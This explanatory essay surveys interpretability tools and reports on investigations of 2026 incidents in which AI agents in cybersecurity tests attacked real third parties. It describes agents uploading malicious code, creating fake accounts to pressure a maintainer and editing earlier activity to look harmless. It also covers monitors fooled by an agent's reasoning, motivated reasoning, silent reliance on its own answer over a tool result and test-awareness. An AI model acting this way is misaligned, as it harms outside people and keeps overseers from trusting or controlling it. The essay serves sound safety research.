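The same method works on image classifiers. The kettle scored 0.21 for "kettle" when pictured on the lawn and 0.88 when pictured on the kitchen counter, a gap of 0.67. If copying one set of activations from the counter version into the lawn version raised the lawn version's score to 0.80, it would close 88 percent of the gap. If copying another set raised the score only to 0.25, it would close 6 percent, and the investigator would look more closely at the first set.

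In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied patching to three small language models. They collected arithmetic problems that a model solved in one version but failed when they changed the characters' names or wrote "$5" as "5 dollars". They took 60 of these failures from each model. Copying activations from the version the model had solved corrected 43 failures in Llama-3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5.

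Whether a single layer appears responsible for Qwen's failures depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activations. Han and colleagues also tried setting the output of one MLP or attention part to zero. Zeroing a single MLP corrected 29 of the same 60 failures, and in Mistral, zeroing one attention part corrected 27. Zeros are an unnatural replacement, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and disrupting a model may change a wrong answer without revealing what caused it.

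Locating a failure also did not make it easy to repair. For Llama-3, the researchers tried retraining the layers they had identified and, separately, adding a fixed correction to the activations. The better method fixed 12.2 percent of a larger set of failures, compared with 7.2 percent for Qwen and 5.2 percent for Mistral.

### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

Patching can give a much clearer result on a single error. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. At temperature zero, the model always wrongly chose 9.11 when the prompt was in a question-and-answer format and always chose 9.8 when it was in a simpler format. Sandoval copied activations from the simple format into the failing one. Copying all of layer 10's activations never corrected the answer, but copying only its attention output did so in all 1,000 trials.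 Copying in the opposite direction produced the error in the simple format.

Nobody would have guessed from the model's answers that the tenth of its 32 layers was the place to intervene, and the test in both directions is good evidence that this layer's attention output affects the error. But 1,000 repeats of one prompt at temperature zero provide little more evidence than a single run. The repair also failed on the only other pair of numbers that clearly produced the error, 10.9 and 10.11. The paper is also inconsistent about how much of the attention output has to be copied, requiring all 32 components in one passage and any eight even-numbered ones in another.

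### Breaking activations into features

Patching shows where information matters but not what the information is. Single neurons are a poor guide, because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few more meaningful units, called features. If *h* is the list of activations, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern for feature *i*, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly that feature is active, a common version minimises

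‖*h* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* *d<sub>i</sub>*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>*

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Other versions limit the number of active features. The one Sandoval used had 32,768 features, of which 50 could be active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. If the passages all mention Texas, the feature probably represents Texas, though a label can miss a lot of detail.

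An attribution graph links features into a series of steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a replacement model that uses features to imitate the original model's MLP layers. They then estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the weakest links.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a replacement model with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Claude added 36 and 59, a graph of how these features affected one another showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, with features for adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 leading to one for sums that end in 5. The closest number to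 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It said it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned the explanation by imitating its training data. Claude gave the explanation after it had already answered in one word, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer, as a chain of thought could.

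The difference would matter if Claude had made a mistake, such as answering 85. Its own account would imply that it forgot to carry the 1, while the graph would imply that it got the last digit right but underestimated the size of the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked the main steps it shows by changing features in Claude itself. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude completed a journal citation, correctly predicting the year 1995 from the volume number. Replacing that feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the prediction to 1998. In another test, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing Claude's Texas features with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

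These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original's activations, so the researchers fill the gap with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. If Claude gave a wrong answer because it attended to the wrong sentence, the graph might show the effects of that mistake but not why Claude attended to that sentence.

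### 45,543 explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can pass tests like these. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "exclusive or". It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check a very large number of possible explanations.

A network can compute this function in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. A full explanation has to state which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

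Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network, that still gave the right output every time when everything else was removed. They then listed the ways of assigning a logical step to each neuron that were consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods of computing the function and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the method, made the corresponding change inside the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both methods, so even these interventions could not establish which method the network was using.

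The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search for circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search for matches. No network had only one circuit explanation.

"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a network's behaviour on it can rule out few explanations. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, and the far more varied behaviour of a language model might reduce it further. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that their results may not apply to language models, but think anyone who says the results don't apply should have to show why.

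An investigator diagnosing a failure needs to choose between two explanations only if they lead to different repairs or predict failures on different inputs. If they predict failures on different inputs, the investigator can run the model on those inputs and see which prediction is right.

### Descriptions in prose

Graphs and lists of features take a long time to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training minimises the average of

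‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the list of activations, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse, but the formula doesn't require every statement to be true. Before this training, the researchers teach the first copy to imitate another model's guesses about what a language model would be attending to, so its descriptions sound plausible from the start. In one test on a text about Korean historical records, a description named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general subject rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing only once.

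The researchers could check these claims against the input text. They have no such check for the kind of claim an investigator would most like to use, such as a claim that the model suspects a trick or has already chosen its answer. The copy that writes the description is also a large language model, and it might infer something that was not in the activations.

Anthropic, which developed the tool, warns in a 2026 assessment of incidents with its agents that these autoencoders "can confabulate". It trusts a description more when a second tool, which scores single words, indicates a similar concept. But it trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a slightly odd reason to prefer them, given the results with planted hints. Anthropic also regrets having earlier made strong claims about what Claude believed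 based only on what Claude had said.

### Russian answers and a rigged calculator

The best argument for these tools is that they have suggested causes people might not otherwise have considered. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the obvious explanation, that the word triggered the switch, seems to be wrong. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

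The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples. Retraining the model without these examples would be the most direct test of whether they caused the failure.

Another error involved a rigged tool. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the tool returned 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. From the transcript alone, it could have been covering up the tool's result or failing to use it. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer,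 so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while Claude was reading the problem, and they outweighed "ends in 92" when it answered.

The researchers tested a third case by changing the model's activations. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers would earn a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations at one token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the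 original failure depended on small details of the prompt and the arithmetic, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

### Predicting which edit will change the answer

A correct explanation of an error should help someone predict when the error will go away. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on failures that nobody had planted. In one, the researchers asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 runs, its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 runs, so the misleading names were the main cause.

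An AI agent found thousands of odd behaviours like this and tested edits to each prompt. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models the researchers studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

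The result is unfavourable to the tools, although three of the four researchers also worked on one of them, the natural language autoencoder. In an earlier test, that tool had helped agents find a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such deliberately trained flaws may be easier to read from a model's activations than ordinary mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder had explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases.

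The test did not cover activation patching or other interventions, because these could have nearly given away the answer. It also did not measure how useful the tools are when nobody has thought of an edit to try, as with the Russian replies. But an investigator who can run the model and has a few ideas can test them directly. In this study, a full investigation with 5 to 15 edited prompts cost one or two dollars.

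Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of these experiments to train models to predict how edits would affect their own answers. The trained models became substantially better at this, including on the older test of whether removing a hint would change their answer. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful than predictions to someone who has no particular cause in mind.

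## How were the 2026 incidents with AI agents investigated?

Testing edits to a short prompt costs a dollar or two, but in the summer of 2026 investigators had to explain failures by AI agents that had taken hundreds or thousands of actions, sometimes over more than ten hours. They could not repeat the original runs, because the agents had acted against real people and companies.

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In a few runs, they used the open internet to act against third parties without authorisation. Anthropic found four such incidents in its own testing, and AISI found one. The most serious behaviour in both sets came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only.

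### Finding the cases

AISI learned of its incident on July 28, when unusual data leaving a test machine set off a security alarm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a review of 122 runs with seven models. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, the earliest from three days before the alarm. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

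Anthropic had no alarm for such incidents and began looking for them after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But the search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

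Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The transcript can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Claude's reasoning had led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

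### How much was the test to blame?

All of these tests had faults. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because the environment was misconfigured. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, but in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted limits. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

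One of Anthropic's incidents involved an unreleased research model whose target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model attacked other companies' systems. To find out whether the impossible task had contributed, the investigators replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end the task if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the investigators added the instruction later in the run, when the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

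A working way to quit would probably have prevented this incident. The early Opus 4.6 tried its command for quitting, but the command did not work. The model tried seven more times over the rest of the run.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package "believing it was part of a simulation".

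This explanation was based only on Claude's chain of thought, which kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew it on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after finding that Claude had concluded the internet was a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. AISI had been more careful, writing in its first report that it could not yet be certain what its agent had believed.

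In the September assessment, investigators read the model's reasoning, questioned the model at paused points in the transcript, examined its activations, and resampled edited transcripts.

Reading Mythos 5's reasoning showed how it responded to signs that the internet was real. It wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real site would be wrong, then that it was fairly confident the site was simulated. The main limitation of this method is that models do not write down everything that influences them, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

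To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise this evidence at all, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each result that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly done so in three cases, or about 1 percent. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent. (Three cases would be 1 percent of roughly 300, so these figures apparently do not cover all of the run's nearly 1,900 actions.)

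The gap between 79 and 1 percent overstates the bias. The copies had to answer whether each result was real, but nobody asked Mythos 5 that during the incident. Mythos 5 also had a reason to expect a simulation, because it was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Still, if both sets of percentages cover the same results, at least half of those results must have looked real to the copies but simulated to Mythos 5.

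The same comparison is fairer for the research model because it covers a period when the model was debating this question. Its reasoning treated 31 percent of the evidence as real, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy of the model.

### Questioning a paused model

Investigators can also cut off a transcript at any point, insert a question as though a person had interrupted the run, and sample the model's answers. Anthropic could follow how the answers changed by doing this at many points.

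Soon after Mythos 5 decided to upload the malicious package, it acknowledged in up to 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, that share had fallen to roughly 15 percent, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Meanwhile, the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time in the ordinary version of the question and 27 percent when the investigators called its answer a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but takes it as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people. The difference shows that the answers were not simply reports of a fixed belief, though it does not establish that the private answers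 were the honest ones.

When Mythos 5 wrote that harm was possible, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it retracted that statement and wrote that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in 7 percent.

The answers this method produces depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real, but 75 percent of the time it said that it had authorisation. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it had none. The second question may have made the model consider something it had overlooked, or the model may have agreed because the question implied the answer.

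### What the activations added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools. The first, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real. The second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It detected words of doubt, such as "perhaps", slightly more often where the reasoning described the environment as simulated than in comparable passages (11.6 percent of positions against 8.2 percent).

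The autoencoder also described about 4 percent of Mythos 5's reassuring answers as rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these phrases may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and takes them as weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express.

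### Resampling edited transcripts

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, with or without edits. It is arguably the most informative of the four methods, because investigators can change one thing and measure what the model then does.

The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated. If so, making the internet look more real should have reduced the attacks. They added signs of a real system at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package. The share of runs in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs, the same as without the added signs. Its statements about the simulation therefore do not seem to have controlled its actions.

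However, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload when the latest tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, though in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

For Opus 4.7, authorisation mattered more than realism:

| Version of the transcript | Runs that acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 69% |
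| Added record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Added notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Added message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version. If so, the first two rows differ by one run. After the notice, most of the remaining actions only read data. The most direct fix for this model would be to state clearly what it is allowed to touch.

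Resampling also made one event less reassuring. The research model had eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but when investigators replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

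Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its turn, but 40 percent of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

These replays differ from the original runs in ways that could affect the results. Another Claude model simulated the tool results, and the transcript before the chosen point often already contained misconduct, which a model may continue. AI graders classified most of the outputs. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between versions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect all versions similarly.

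### AISI's edited summaries

When a long task produces more text than a model can process at once, the software has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. This step is called compaction. AISI's investigators used these summaries to change the information available to Mythos 5.

In the worst AISI run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, compacted the transcript at the point just before the model submitted the code. The model's own summary had called the maintainer a "persona", so they first replaced such words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

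The investigators gave Mythos 5 each edited summary and either let it resume the task, with another model simulating the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But its actions did not change, and even with all 16 edits it continued the attack or took steps to prepare it in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

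The prohibition had a large effect, though 3 runs in 25 is consistent with a true rate from about 3 to 31 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would usually put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might follow it more reliably.

In Anthropic's replays, a single clear statement that the host was real stopped the original upload, but AISI's 16 edits had no such effect. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result and watched for a few turns. AISI put its edits in a summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and Anthropic's reminders had lost much of their effect after three. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also concerned different incidents.

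Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, the model may not have reasoned about harm until someone asked about it, so a correct answer to a direct question does not prove that the model took the danger into account while it worked.

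Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 arguments for the maintainer being simulated that they judged clearly invalid. Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants in 90 percent of its answers, though many human developers also keep such files. It cited the date being 2026 in 12 percent, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain their use.

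All the invalid arguments the investigators observed supported continuing the attack, which they take as evidence of "motivated reasoning". This is plausible, but they already knew that the maintainer was real, so they would have more easily overlooked a poor argument for that conclusion. They also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to classify the answers.

### A hundred invented scenarios

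AISI had software generate 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each task began with a summary of failed attempts and offered opportunities to attack someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
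| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The behaviour therefore occurred more than once and in more than one company's models. But the low rates may not all reflect restraint. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is a better reason to expect restraint when an attack is easy.

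Anthropic's own simulation gave very different rates for some of the same models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and the model running its simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Both tests rank Mythos 5 worst by a wide margin, but neither gives a rate that applies to ordinary use.

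### When the replay really is a simulation

Mythos 5 wrongly called its targets simulated during the incidents, but the same claim was correct in the replays. Simulation awareness, meaning a model's stated belief that its environment is simulated, makes the replays hard to interpret because a model might do things in an obvious simulation that it would not do to a real person. In Anthropic's simulation, every run with a severely harmful action also contained a statement that the whole environment or the people in it were fake.

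The problem was worst with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of AISI's scenarios. The figure was 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 percent for the other models. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of its main results on the edited summaries. It kept the model in the 100 scenarios because the attacks broke the task's limits even in a simulation, but the 32 percent is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra would do to a real target.

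A model can also behave better because it identifies a scenario as a possible test, which would make the measured rate too low. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 percent of the scenarios, while the newer Claude models mentioned it much more often. Their lower attack rates could therefore reflect better training, a greater tendency to identify scenarios as possible tests, or both.

Anthropic and AISI differ mostly in how confident they are about why biased reasoning declined. Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible, while AISI says it cannot tell whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement, with one side crediting training and the other crediting awareness of being evaluated. In a separate test, Anthropic found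 that adding more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning. But that test was also a simulation, so a model could have done well by recognising it as one. Anthropic also acknowledges that its simulations may not predict real-world behaviour.

AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since models had written the same thing while attacking real targets. Models also sometimes write this during ordinary work. OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

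### Looking for a cause in training

The two organisations describe the failure in similar terms. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning and recklessness, and AISI calls it motivated reasoning combined with a mismatch between the model's answers and its actions. Both think the model was trying to complete its task, and neither attributes the attacks to a hidden goal.

AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supported it. It had no access to the training data and calls its evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic did have access and could not find a single cause. It found mild examples of biased reasoning in training, such as a model deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not detect it. The share of episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4 percent early in Mythos 5's training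 to 2.0 percent late in training. This is somewhat at odds with AISI's explanation, since one would expect the share to rise if training had directly rewarded such reasoning. However, these figures depend on AI classifiers, and nothing the classifiers found in training was nearly as severe as the incident.

Anthropic's own four incidents were also too few to establish what Claude would not do. Its assessment of them reported that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions or coordinate with other agents. In the fifth incident, which occurred in AISI's test, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly questioned the malicious code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

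### Outside review

AISI and Anthropic shared findings while investigating the AISI incident, and a few researchers at each could read the complete transcripts. Both published on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, which fits AISI's count. But Anthropic made the model and AISI designed the test, so each had an interest in how people divided the blame.

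METR has no such stake in these incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. The first agreement, signed by September 9, was for eight weeks and could be extended. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a review of either set of incidents.

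Two of METR's other reviews of Anthropic's work, from October and November 2026, cover sections of the company's August risk report and were done under very different terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but did not remove anything. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from that review, but METR could disclose any removal and whether any finding depended on the removed information.

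Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident, so anyone can check Anthropic's reading of the model's reasoning. Checking the resampling results is harder because it requires access to Mythos 5, which, according to iTnews, Anthropic offers only through an invitational programme for defensive cybersecurity work.
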